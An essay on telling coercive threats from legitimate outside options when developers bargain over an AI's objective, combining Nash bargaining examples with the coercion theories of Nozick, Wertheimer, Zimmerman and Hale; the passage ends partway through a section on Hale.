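# Coercive threats and legitimate outside options in bargaining over AI objectives

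## How walk-away options shape an agreement about what an AI should pursue

When several people, companies or states build or own an AI system together, they have to agree on what it should pursue. They seldom want quite the same thing, so they bargain. The outcome depends a good deal on what each party would have if the talks failed. A party can hold out for more if it has a good alternative, or if it can make failure painful for everyone else. Economists have had a mathematical theory of this since 1950. Philosophers and lawyers have written separately about which of these advantages a party may fairly use, mostly with robbers, employers and blackmailers in mind.

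A *bargained AI target* is the objective or set of rules that an AI receives from such an agreement. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, describes the basic situation. Two players, who might be individuals, companies or states, consider building one machine to act for both of them, and they bargain over how much it will prioritise each one's interests. In the simplest version, the machine maximises a weighted sum of two scores, one for how well things go for each player, and the players bargain over the weights. If they cannot agree, they may end up with separate machines that compete with each other. Between states, that could mean an arms race, with less time for each side to make its system safe. The bargainers could also be AIs. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, lists a jointly trained successor's model spec (the document that sets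 out how a model should behave) among the things AIs might one day bargain over.

Suppose two developers have agreed in principle to build one shared AI and are now arguing about how much weight to give each one's principles. One says that unless its principles get more weight, it will pull out and build its own AI. The other makes the same demand but says it will otherwise corrupt its partner's training data. Both are trying to get better terms by pointing to what will happen without a deal. Most people would call the first hard bargaining and the second extortion, but the difference takes some work to explain.

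### Threats, offers and baselines

Each developer has made a *conditional proposal*, which has the form "if you do X I will do Y, and if not I will do Z". A proposal of this form can be either a threat or an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber in an alley or from a drug company with a life-saving medicine.

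To tell threats from offers, we compare a proposal's consequences with a *baseline* situation. A proposal is a *threat* if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline. It is an *offer* if accepting it would leave them better off than the baseline and refusing it would leave them no worse off. If the baseline is what normally happens, the robber is making a threat, because a passer-by who refuses gets hurt, and people who keep their wallets normally don't. The travel salesman is making an offer, because a customer who refuses gets no holiday, and people don't normally get free holidays.

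The baseline can be defined in more than one way. In *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes the course of events that people normally expect from the one that morality requires. A *non-moralized baseline* rests on facts alone, such as what would normally happen or what would have happened without the proposal. A *moralized baseline* rests on what the recipient is owed, or on what the proposer has a right to do. Both baselines give the same result in the robber's case.

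Whether a developer threatens its partner by saying "we will build our own" can depend on what the developer has promised. If it has promised nothing, the partner has no claim on its work, and leaving takes away nothing the partner was owed. But suppose the developer promised a year ago to see the project through, and the partner turned down other collaborators because of that promise. Leaving would then put the partner below what it was owed, so on a moralized baseline the same statement is a threat.

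A purely statistical baseline compares a proposal with what would normally happen. If a developer has been corrupting its partner's data every week for months, more corruption is the normal course, so a proposal to stop in exchange for more weight in the AI's objectives counts as an offer rather than a threat. Strange results like this are one reason some philosophers insist on a moralized baseline.

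### The Nash bargaining solution

An *outside option* is something a party can do, alone or with others, instead of agreeing. Negotiators call the best of these the party's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models as negotiators, defines BATNA as the highest value among a party's outside options. In a bargaining model, the *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no agreement.

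*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) uses the sale of a house as an example. Aruna will sell for no less than £50,000 and Mohan will pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates a surplus of £20,000. If they are equally patient, they will probably settle on £60,000. Now suppose that on any day the housing market might pick up and end their talks, in which case Aruna would make £3,000 elsewhere and Mohan £7,000. These fallbacks total £10,000, which leaves £10,000 of the surplus to bargain over. If each takes their fallback plus half of the rest, the price falls to £58,000. If Aruna's fallback were £8,000 instead, the price would be £60,500.

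The general rule behind this comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. He imagined two rational people who know each other's preferences and bargain equally well, and he set each person's utility (a number for how much they like an outcome) to zero at "no cooperation". Only the comparison of a person's own gains carries meaning, so the solution must not depend on the units in which we measure them. He then asked three things of a solution:

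- There is no other available agreement that both people would prefer.
- If the situation is symmetric, both people gain equally.
- If some agreements drop off the table, and the solution was not among them, the solution stays the same.

The only rule that meets these conditions is to pick the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. To prove this, we can choose units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No available agreement then has gains that add up to more than 2, because otherwise some lottery between that agreement and the first would give a larger product. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where gains add up to 2. In that set, equal gains of 1 are the only solution that is both symmetric and impossible to improve on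 for both parties. Shrinking the set back to the available agreements removes only options the parties would not have picked, so their choice stays the same.

As a formula, the solution is the agreement that maximises

(xA − dA) × (xB − dB)

where xA and xB are what A and B get from the agreement, and dA and dB are what they get without one. Neither may end up below their fallback.

When A and B divide a total weight of 1, B gets whatever A does not, so xB = 1 − xA. The two brackets then always add up to 1 − dA − dB, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Setting xA − dA equal to 1 − xA − dB gives

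A's share = (1 + dA − dB) / 2

Each party gets its fallback plus half of what is left after both fallbacks are subtracted from the total. Nash reached the same result for people who can pay each other in money, and found that both make the same profit.

Using it for an AI's objective simplifies matters by treating weight as a kind of money that both parties value at the same constant rate. In a real system, doubling the weight on a party's goals need not double what that party gets. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of bargaining among agents who cannot communicate, argues that an equal split of the gains only makes sense where such a common currency exists. Critch shows that fixed weights are also a poor design when the parties hold different beliefs about the world, because an agreement that wastes nothing must then shift priority over time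 towards whichever party's beliefs better predict what the machine observes. The example below leaves out both problems.

### One AI, three fallbacks

Parties A and B divide the weight in one AI's objective between them. Having no AI is valued at zero, and anything worse is negative. The example gives A both moves from the opening scene so that we can compare them on equal terms.

| Situation | dA | dB | A's share | B's share | Each party's gain over its fallback |
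|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can build an AI alone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A can build its own AI | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A threatens sabotage | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

If neither party can build anything alone, they need each other equally and split the weight down the middle.

Next, suppose A has the staff and chips to build an AI by itself, which would be worth 0.4 to A. B would get 0.1 by working alone. The fallbacks add up to 0.5 of the total, and the parties split the other 0.5 equally, so A gets 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65.

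Finally, A announces that if the talks fail it will also wreck B's project. The sabotage would lower A's fallback from 0.4 to 0.3 and B's from 0.1 to −0.3. A's share is now (1 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.80.

Being able to build an AI raised A's share by 0.15, and threatening to wreck one raised it by another 0.15. The amounts match because the formula contains only the difference between the two fallbacks. That difference grew by 0.3 when A's fallback improved more than B's, and by another 0.3 when both got worse but B's got worse by more. So in this model, any threat raises the threatener's share if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the threatener. A party's *threat advantage* is the part of its bargaining gain that comes from its ability to make others worse off. Here, A's threat advantage is the second 0.15.

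In the last column of the table, both sides gain 0.50 over their fallbacks under threat of sabotage, the same as when two parties need each other equally. But most of B's gain under threat comes from avoiding damage that A would otherwise do. Compared with what would happen if A simply left, B gains 0.10 from the deal and A gains 0.40.

Nash's 1950 model did not cover this case because he restricted it to situations in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Two developers who go their separate ways meet that condition if their systems don't interfere with each other, but a saboteur does not. Nash treated a more general class of games in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), and the theory of threats that parties choose for their effect on the deal grew out of that work. Still, anyone can enter −0.3 into the simple formula. *When Is a Game a Markov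 Decision Process?* (2026), which connects bargaining theory to the training of AI agents by reward, describes the disagreement point as a fallback that the designer must specify and usually leaves implicit. An engineer who programs an AI to mediate by Nash's rule has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, whether sabotage counts as part of that fallback.

### Does the option belong in the formula at all?

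Economists have their own reason for leaving out some alternatives. In the earlier example, Aruna expects £60,000 from Mohan. Muthoo argues that a fixed offer of £59,000 from another buyer would be useless to her as a bargaining tool. Mohan knows that she would rather take his £60,000, so he can ignore the other offer. Only an offer above £60,000 would force him to raise his price, and then only enough to match it.

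If A's own AI works like that second buyer, A's share stays at 0.50, because an alternative worth 0.4 is worse than the even split A would get anyway. If it works like the change in the housing market, which can end the talks whether or not anyone wants that, it belongs in the disagreement point and A gets 0.65. The running example treats A's AI as part of the disagreement point. Which case fits a real negotiation depends partly on whether talks end only when somebody chooses to leave, so the 0.65 can be disputed on factual grounds as well as moral ones.

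The threat of sabotage looks even weaker by this reasoning. Once B has refused, A gets 0.4 by walking away quietly and 0.3 by carrying out the sabotage, so A would rather walk away. Muthoo advises disregarding threats that the other side would not want to carry out when the time came, and if B can be sure of A's preferences, B can refuse and lose nothing.

This protection fails if A can bind itself in advance. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans cannot, for instance by showing each other the procedure that will govern their decisions. In his model, each side reports a demand and what it will do if bargaining fails, which may be to leave the contested resource alone or to start a conflict. If A is bound to carry out sabotage, B can no longer treat the threat as empty. The threat can still be illegitimate, just as a robber with a loaded gun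 makes a credible threat without having any right to make it.

### Where a difference in legitimacy could come from

One could reply that the formula only predicts what each side will get. If threats work, a good prediction has to include them, and there is nothing to justify. Nash's wording allows this reading, since he describes the solution as the satisfaction each person "should expect to get", but he also speaks of "fair bargains". Moral philosophers took up the fair-bargain reading early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Richard Braithwaite argued in his 1954 inaugural lecture that many questions about distributive justice have the same structure as Nash's problem. People who use a bargaining solution to decide what an AI *should* pursue are using it as Braithwaite did, so they need to give B some reason for its 0.20.

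One practical reason to count outside options, which Critch points out, is that a shared AI will not exist unless sharing it is attractive enough to each party. If A could get 0.6 alone, it would reject an even split. But this argument only shows that A must get at least as much as it could get alone. If A could get 0.4 alone, it would accept 0.5, so giving it 0.65 needs a different defence, perhaps that A contributes more to the project and deserves more from it. Nor does the argument support counting threats of sabotage, because A would get less by carrying out the sabotage than by leaving.

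Treutlein goes further. He worries that a disagreement point based on threats leads to agreement through coercion, and he finds it reasonable to assume that rational agents would refuse to give in. If so, B should not measure its gains from the threatened outcome. But he adds that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome we choose as the default. This is the baseline problem again, and the formula cannot settle it because the default is one of its inputs.

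Philosophers disagree about why it is fair for some walk-away options to raise a party's share of the weight and unfair for others. Some appeal to what B is owed, and others try to use only facts, without moral premises. A *purpose test* depends on whether A proposes the harm to change B's choice or for independent reasons. A *refusal test* classifies a proposal as extortion if B would be better off being known never to accept proposals of this kind, and as trade otherwise. Some bargaining theorists have changed the bargaining solution so that threats gain nothing. There are also thought experiments about AI built to serve everyone, laboratory experiments with people and with language models, and court rulings on threats by officials. The tests must then handle more complicated cases than A and B: a company that leaves to build a rival AI, people who withhold their data, labour or computing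 power, and a government that retaliates against a developer who refuses its terms.

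## Coercion judged by what people are owed: Nozick and Wertheimer

The modern debate about threats began with the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". Nozick asked exactly when one person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing something. In the running example, P is party A, Q is party B, and A wants B not to refuse A's terms.

Nozick started from a definition by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and revised it case by case. A course handout, *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), reconstructs the steps. Suppose P shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" as a threat to shoot, but Q stops only because Q has noticed a loose rock overhead and takes the shout for a friendly warning. P has not coerced Q, so Nozick required that Q know about the threat. If Q understands the threat but doesn't care about it, and complies only because P would otherwise be upset, that isn't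 coercion either, so Q must be acting partly to avoid what P threatened. And someone who says "if you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off" may well silence a speaker, but a speaker who carries on is no worse off than one who stops. So Q must also expect to do worse by defying P than by complying.

With these repairs, P coerces Q out of an action when:

- P knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does the action.
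- The consequence makes the action substantially less attractive to Q, and this is part of P's reason for attaching it.
- Q knows about the threat and believes that defying it would be worse than complying.
- Q does not do the action, partly in order to avoid the consequence.

If B gives in to A's threat to corrupt its training data, all of this is true. If B refuses, Nozick would say that A only attempted coercion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most later writers agree. This distinction matters less here than in a criminal trial, because we want to know which proposals A may make.

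A threat differs from a warning in P's reason for attaching the consequence. Nozick's example is an employer who announces, before a vote on forming a union, that the business will close if the union wins. This is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and commits to closing only to frighten the voters. It is a warning if the employer would rather close than deal with a union and only wants people to know. The harder case is an employer who would close anyway if the union won, but announces this to sway the vote. Nozick leaned towards calling this a warning too, because the employer's reason for closing isn't to make voting for the union less attractive. A is in much the same position when it tells B that it will build its own AI. It hopes to move B, but it would build the AI anyway because doing so is worth 0.4 to it.

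### Two meanings of "normal"

These conditions leave the word "threat" undefined. Scott Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, points out that a bookseller who raises his prices could meet every condition Nozick places on the coercer, because he "threatens" to keep the book unless the buyer pays more. To tell him apart from a robber, Nozick compared the proposed consequence with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". That phrase could describe either a non-moralized baseline or a moralized one.

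Nozick imagined a case in which judging a proposal by what usually happens gives a different answer from judging it by what ought to happen. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain thing. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, like the proposal to stop corrupting a partner's data every week. But it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, and almost everyone thinks the slave is being threatened.

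Another of Nozick's cases suggests that the moral baseline should not always take precedence. A drug dealer tells a regular, addicted customer that he will no longer accept money and will supply drugs only if the customer beats up a certain person. Nobody owes an addict drugs, so on a moral baseline the dealer takes away nothing the customer is entitled to. Nozick still considered this a threat, because the dealer would be cutting off a supply the customer had every reason to count on. If a stranger with no history of selling to the addict made the same proposal, Nozick would have called it only an offer.

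*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* observes that Nozick gives priority to morality in one case and to the usual course of events in the other. Kiener explains that, under Nozick's rule, when the two baselines differ we should use "the course of events that the recipient of the action prefers". This rule makes both proposals threats. The slave would rather live in a world where nobody beats him, so we use the moral baseline, and the addict would rather go on buying drugs for money, so we use the usual one.

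Both parts of this answer drew objections. According to Kiener, Joel Feinberg objected in 1986 to the way Nozick understood the normal and moral baselines, while Lyons (1975), in *Welcome Threats and Coercive Offers*, objected to using the recipient's preference to choose between them. Lyons was writing when writers in American law journals were worried about officials' power to withhold benefits such as government contracts, academic grants and tariff protection. People who have been receiving a benefit nearly always prefer to keep it, whether or not they are owed it.

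A case in which A has been generous shows why that is a problem. Suppose A has lent B spare chips every month without promising to continue, and now says the loans will stop unless B accepts less weight in the AI's objective. B would prefer the loans to go on, so under Nozick's rule this is a threat. But A is only proposing to stop doing a favour. If that is a threat, nobody who regularly does a bargaining partner a favour is free to stop. The rule can also fail to protect the people it was meant to protect. A slave who has been beaten for years might come to believe he deserves it and prefer the customary arrangement. The rule would then count his owner's proposal as an offer.

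Michael Gorr, another critic, asked why the recipient's preference should matter only when the baselines differ, and he let it decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this would find coercion almost everywhere. An electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay their bills would be coercing them, because they would prefer free electricity. Gorr himself accepted some odd results. If Jones strongly disapproves of Smith's television habit, and Smith proposes to give it up for a fee, Gorr counts the proposal as coercive.

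Judging a proposal by what usually happens can make a poorer offer look like a threat, even where nobody's rights are in doubt. The handout *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026) describes Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than usual, but he has only made them a poorer offer. A developer who asks for more weight this year than last year is also only making a poorer offer, unless it had promised to keep its old terms.

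### Wertheimer and the law of duress

The political theorist Alan Wertheimer set aside the recipient's preference and asked what the recipient has a right to. He developed his theory in *Coercion* (1987), which became the standard work on the subject, by studying how American courts treat pressure in cases about contracts, confessions, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical procedures.

Wertheimer's main model was the law of duress, under which a person can escape a contract that someone else wrongfully forced on them. In *Legal and Extra-Legal Voluntariness*, Wertheimer (1983) states the theory as a two-part test. A person agrees involuntarily if and only if someone in fact compels them to agree and it is wrong to compel them. He took the second part directly from contract law. In its 1932 *Restatement of Contracts*, which he quotes, the American Law Institute wrote that "acts or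 threats cannot constitute duress unless they are wrongful", however much pressure they exert.

To show why pressure alone isn't enough, he compares a gunman with a defendant in a lawsuit. A patient sues for $1,000,000 over medical malpractice. The defendant offers $200,000 and threatens a long trial if the patient refuses. The patient, who might lose in court, feels there is no choice but to take the money. Even if the pressure is extreme, the settlement is voluntary, because people are entitled to defend themselves in court. The gunman's victim also feels there is no choice, but that agreement is worthless because the gunman had no right to put the victim in that position.

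Plea bargaining was the harder case. A prosecutor offers a light sentence in return for a guilty plea, and a defendant who refuses risks a heavy one at trial. The philosopher Kenneth Kipnis compared this to a gunman's offer to spare someone's life in exchange for their money. Yet the US Supreme Court has held that most negotiated pleas are voluntary. It also ruled, in *Garrity v. New Jersey*, that a state may not threaten to fire a police officer for refusing to testify in a corruption investigation. Wertheimer thought his test made these rulings consistent because, in the Court's view, the prosecutor does nothing wrong in an ordinary plea bargain, whereas the state did wrong in *Garrity*. He claimed only that the Court's position was coherent, since the Court might be mistaken about what prosecutors may do.

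A wrongful threat isn't enough by itself to make an agreement coerced either. Wertheimer's critic Michael Philips imagined a gallery owner who threatens to destroy the journals and photographs of an artist's dead grandparents unless the artist exhibits only at his gallery for five years. Wertheimer agreed that the threat was immoral but doubted that it left the artist no choice. He cited *Kaplan v. Kaplan*, in which a husband had signed property over to his wife after she threatened to publicise his affairs. Even assuming her threat was wrongful, the court would not say that the prospect of embarrassment had taken away his ability to make a contract.

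In 1983 Wertheimer called the question of compulsion an empirical one. In his 1987 book, he asked whether the recipient had any *reasonable* choice except to give in, which is partly a moral question. A threatened beating may leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it doesn't make murder reasonable. Edmundson, in *Coercion Redivivus*, calls the theory "thoroughly moralized" because applying either half of it requires moral judgments.

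How much the courts support Wertheimer's theory is open to dispute. Wright, in *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law*, argues that the law has no reasonably determinate idea of coercion, either in general or in any particular area. If so, Wertheimer partly read into the law the pattern he found there. But the wording of the *Restatement* does require a wrong, so at least that half of the theory doesn't rest only on Wertheimer's interpretation.

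### Three ways to set the baseline

Wertheimer did not think a single baseline would suit every purpose. He described three tests, which the handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) explains using a case in which someone in a boat proposes to rescue a drowning man if he agrees to pay $10,000.

- The *statistical test* projects what would happen without the proposal. The man would drown, so he is getting an offer.
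- The *moral test* looks at what the man has a right to. If the person in the boat has a duty to rescue him, making the rescue conditional on payment is a threat.
- The *phenomenological test* looks at how the proposal seems to the man himself. People often judge a proposal from where they think they are, which need not be where they have a right to be.

Something similar could happen between developers. Suppose A finds a flaw that will ruin B's system within weeks. A would lose nothing by explaining it, but asks for more weight first. On the statistical test this is an offer, because B would otherwise have remained unaware of the flaw. On the moral test, whether it is an offer or a threat depends on whether A has a duty to warn B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* raises the same doubt about the drowning man. If refusing an easy rescue violates nobody's rights,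 a rescuer can demand an exorbitant price without threatening anyone.

For Wertheimer, the right test for coercion depends on why we are asking. The facts that make a confession invalid may not be enough to free someone from responsibility for a crime. *Utilitarian Theory of Duress* (1999), citing his book, notes that duress is harder to prove for a criminal defendant than for a party to a civil dispute. Similarly, whether B can get out of an agreement with A, whether B is to blame for harm it does to others under that agreement, and whether A should have gained any weight from its threat can have different answers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Wertheimer's analysis requires a moral baseline whenever we ask whether coercion is wrongful or reduces someone's responsibility, and the question about A's extra weight is one of these cases.

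### Building and sabotage

Suppose A owns its chips, has promised B nothing, and has a right to build its own AI. B is then owed no more than the 0.1 it gets by working alone, so A does not threaten B by announcing that it will leave, even if B badly needs A and finds the announcement alarming.

Sabotage would push B down to −0.3. B has a right not to have its data corrupted, so this is 0.4 below what B is owed, and A is making a threat. Whether the threat also coerces B depends on B's alternatives. If B has clean backups, or can quickly get a court order against A, refusing may be reasonable. Like Philips's artist, B would then face a wrongful threat but might still be bound by any agreement it signed. If the sabotage would put B out of business before a court could act, B has no reasonable alternative and the agreement fails Wertheimer's test.

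The wrongfulness of a threat should be enough to exclude it when setting the disagreement point. B's having kept backups gives A no better claim to extra weight. So a mediator who accepts the moral approach would leave out the sabotage and use the fallbacks that result when both sides respect each other's rights, which returns A's share to 0.65.

Some defenders of moralized views also restrict threats to do things one has a right to do. Suppose A knows that B has broken a safety law, and says it will report B unless B gives up some weight. A has a right to report B and doesn't owe B silence. Kiener describes views on which the proposal is still illegitimate, as in blackmail, because the threatened act has no proper connection with the demand. Threatening to leave and build a rival AI doesn't look like blackmail in this respect, because A's demand is about how the shared project will run,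 and leaving is what A would do if it disliked the result.

A bargain can be bad even when nobody has been coerced. Wertheimer notes that plea bargains might be voluntary and still be something that should be abolished, for instance because they lead to punishments that have little to do with what people deserve. Similarly, A's right to leave doesn't settle whether 0.65 is a fair share.

### When the rights themselves are in dispute

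All of this assumes that we know what A and B have a right to do. We usually know this when a robber demands a wallet, but parties may be bargaining over AI partly because they disagree about what each has a right to do.

Suppose A's own AI would rely on data that B brought to the shared project. A says the data became common property, and B says it only lent the data for joint use. Without the data, A's own AI would be worth 0.2 to A instead of 0.4. Or suppose B makes the much larger claim that building a very powerful AI puts everyone at risk, and that no developer may do this outside a jointly controlled project. If B is right, both parties' legitimate fallbacks are zero.

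| What the parties have a right to do | dA | dB | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A may build its own AI and use the data | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| A may build its own AI, but not with B's data | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Nobody may build a powerful AI outside a joint project | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Every row excludes sabotage, but A's share still varies by 0.15 depending on whose view of the rights is correct, which is as much as A could have gained by threatening sabotage. On the view in the last row, "we will build our own" is also a threat to do something A has no right to do. A would reply that it is only declining to cooperate. Both parties can fully accept Wertheimer's theory and still accuse each other of coercion.

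Computing power raises the same problem. A supplier that has provided B with chips for years might say it will stop unless it gets some control over the AI's objective. This is a threat only if B has some claim to continued supply. A contract would settle whether B has one. Without a contract, B might argue that it built its whole project around the supply, and the supplier might answer that it never agreed to keep B in business.

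Developers and the people whose data they use for training disagree in a similar way about what anyone loses through a refusal. *Highway to (Digital) Surveillance*, a study of insurers that ask clients for personal data, describes two extreme views. According to one, people are coerced whenever a company makes data a condition of any benefit. According to the other, they are never coerced if they could refuse without significant harm. The study looks for a position between the two, and deciding what counts as significant harm requires a separate argument.

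If a state is justified in punishing developers who break a safety law, threatening to punish them doesn't leave them with less than they are owed. Edmundson concludes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a just state enforcing just laws isn't coercing anyone. Wertheimer and several others prefer to call this justified coercion, because threatening someone with jail can be wrong in one respect but right overall. Either way, a developer who thinks the law is unjust will call the same penalty a threat, and the dispute will then be about whether the law is just.

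David Zimmerman made this complaint about wage labour in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981). He argued that if coercion is defined morally, we have to settle questions of right before we can settle any dispute about coercion.

Wertheimer accepted that dependence. He described voluntariness as a moral matter from the start, and he denied that his theory contained any view about which proposals are wrong. Philips had argued that the theory assumes a state that interferes a good deal in private bargains. Wertheimer answered that a believer in laissez-faire could use the same test with a very short list of wrongs, and an interventionist with a long one. We have to work out what each side was entitled to do before we can conclude that someone was coerced, and he did not intend the theory to settle those entitlements.

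I think this reply is sound as far as it goes, and the theory does more work than the objection allows.

Most bargainers agree on many rights. Nobody seriously claims a right to corrupt a partner's data, so the sabotage case is settled even if people disagree about the others. In those other cases, an accusation of extortion becomes a narrower question about a contract, a dataset or an acceptable level of risk. Before either party knows who will want to leave, they can sometimes settle such questions by agreeing who keeps the data if the project ends. If they haven't, a mediator who uses Wertheimer's test has to decide who owns the data before deciding whether anyone made a threat.

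## Coercion judged without moral premises: Zimmerman, Hale and their critics

Defining coercion in terms of rights is inconvenient for a mediator, who must settle who owns what before calling anything a threat. Some philosophers see a deeper fault in the definition. When B complains that A's proposal is coercive, B means to give a reason why A shouldn't make it. If "coercive" only means that A is threatening to violate B's rights, B could give that reason by citing the rights, without calling the proposal coercive.

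Kiener reports that critics accuse moralized theories of making the concept of coercion redundant, of arguing in a circle, and of getting the order of explanation backwards. The argument is circular when someone uses a claim of coercion to establish the same right that the claim depends on. Suppose B argues that no developer may build a powerful AI alone, because doing so would coerce everyone else. If B then says it would be coercion because no developer has a right to do it, B has assumed the conclusion. Sabotage doesn't raise this problem, because we can explain why corrupting B's data is wrong (it ruins B's work) without mentioning coercion. So the charge of circularity is fair against only some uses of a moralized theory.

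The complaint about the order of explanation comes from David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers*, where he argued that many threats and offers are wrong because they are coercive, whereas a moralized theory makes them coercive because they are wrong. In *Taking liberties*, Zimmerman (2002) extended the argument to freedom in general. He calls a concept "essentially moralized" if the conditions for applying it refer to prior, independent rights and wrongs. Freedom understood this way is "derivative", so it can't be one of the basic facts that make an institution good or bad.

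Nozick wrote in 1974 that when other people's actions limit someone's choices, whether that person chooses voluntarily depends on whether the others were entitled to act as they did. Anyone who accepts this can't defend a system of property on the ground that it leaves people free, because they would need to know whether the property rights were justified before they could tell whether anyone was free.

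Moralized theories also have trouble with rightful threats. A prison guard tells a justly convicted prisoner to return to the cell or lose a week's exercise. If the guard has a right to do this, then on a moralized baseline the threat is not coercive, which is an odd conclusion. J. R. Lucas called imprisonment the paradigm form of coercion in 1966. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers before Nozick identified coercion with force and threats of force, including the state's rightful use of them.

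Wertheimer's preferred label, justified coercion, suggests a broader test, under which a threat to infringe a right counts as coercion even when something else outweighs that right. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, gives an example that this test would wrongly include. The owner of a walled garden lets a visitor in only if the visitor first signs a contract. Keeping people out restricts their movement, but nobody would release the visitor from the contract for that reason.

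Garnett also sets out the main argument in favour of moralizing, using two cases adapted from Wertheimer. A private pharmacist sells a customer urgently needed medicine for a reasonable $50. A public pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine for free, demands a $50 kickback. Both pharmacists refuse to hand over the medicine without the money, and both customers pay. Only the second customer seems entitled to get the money back, apparently because only that customer had a right to the medicine.

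A critic could answer that there is a factual difference too, since public pharmacists don't usually charge. Garnett grants that one can always find some factual difference by looking hard enough, but he argues that it matters only because a moral difference comes with it. A non-moral theory therefore needs a factual difference that matters by itself.

### Offers that coerce

Zimmerman proposed judging coercion by whether the proposer is keeping the recipient out of a better position. He was writing about workers who must choose between a badly paid job and starvation. Nozick thought that employers who act within their rights don't coerce such workers. He also denied that offers can coerce at all. According to *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, his reason was that coercion reduces the range of things a person can do. A job offer adds to that range, so on this view it can't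 be coercive.

Zimmerman agreed that employers make offers, and that a starving worker is better off with the job than without it. But he thought we should also ask how the worker came to be starving. An encyclopedia entry on the debate, also titled *Coercive Wage Offers*, quotes his two conditions. Wage offers can coerce when:

- Workers would strongly prefer some other starting situation to the one they are in when the offer arrives, and that other situation is technologically and economically feasible.
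- Capitalists prevent them from having it.

Zimmerman illustrated this with a desert island. One employer strands a man there and then offers him a job at unfair wages. The man will starve if he refuses, so he gains a great deal by accepting. The offer is still coercive, because he would much rather be at home, where he could find better work, and the employer prevented that by stranding him. A second employer finds a man already stranded and offers him the same job at the same wage. This employer exploits the man but isn't keeping him from anything better, and so does not coerce him.

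Both men choose between the same job and starvation, so their options alone don't distinguish the cases. Zimmerman also doesn't need to assume that stranding people is wrong. If a court had lawfully exiled the man and then offered him work, it would still be keeping him from a better situation, so the offer would still be coercive. Because the theory doesn't require coercion to involve a wrong, it avoids the trouble over the prison guard.

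Some philosophers doubt that it matters who caused the predicament. Kiener describes Joel Feinberg's case of a millionaire who offers to pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child, but only if she sleeps with him. The millionaire did nothing to make her poor or the child ill. Feinberg had included active constraint among his conditions for coercion, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he seems to have weakened or dropped it to count this case as coercion. Under Zimmerman's conditions, the millionaire, like the second employer, would be taking advantage of a misfortune but not coercing anyone. Readers who think the millionaire coerces the woman will find Zimmerman's account too narrow.

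Lawrence Alexander argued in 1983 that Zimmerman's account of coercion is far too wide. Capitalists could give all their capital to their workers, the workers would prefer this, and capitalists prevent it simply by keeping what they have. Essentially every wage offer would then be coercive, whereas Zimmerman wanted to pick out particular ones. The same reasoning undermines the island example. The second employer could give the stranded man the whole business, or a free passage home, and doesn't, so his offer would be coercive too. To distinguish the two employers, Zimmerman needs a difference between preventing something and declining to provide it.

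Alexander's other challenge was more general. Zimmerman reports in *More on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983) that Alexander thought whether wage offers leave workers free had no moral importance of its own, and that people should argue directly about whether property is justly distributed. Part of Zimmerman's answer was that exploitation and coercion may not be clearly distinct. The more of a worker's added value the employer keeps, the more likely it is that employers are shutting workers out of something better. Low pay is therefore evidence of coercion, but not proof, because on the island both employers pay equally badly.

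### Hale on the power to withhold

Alexander presented the conclusion that nearly every wage offer is coercive as an absurdity, but the legal theorist Robert Hale had embraced it sixty years earlier. Hale's *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923) reviewed a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and otherwise mostly leave markets alone. Hale replied that those markets are full of compulsion.

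He started from the fact that property law orders everyone except the owner to keep off a thing, and lets the owner lift that order. A person who wants a bag of peanuts pays five cents to have the order lifted. The same law forbids a person without money to eat any of the food that exists, farm any piece of land, or use anyone's machines, even though no law forbids eating in general. Owners will seldom lift these prohibitions for nothing, so the person works for an employer.

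Hale argued that workers can coerce employers too, because they can refuse to work. He compared an employer who pays high wages with a slave owner who feeds his slaves. The slave owner provides food because hungry slaves work badly, not because anyone forces him to. The employer pays more because the workers want more and might otherwise leave, so to that extent he submits to them. Hale insisted that he wasn't condemning anybody by calling this coercion.

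He then went through the ways people usually try to stop the concept from spreading so far.

If a driver said "pay me a thousand dollars and I will take care to brake when I see you on the road", most people would call it a threat, even though the driver is only proposing not to do something. This is a problem for one view, which holds that threats concern harmful acts and that withholding help is different.

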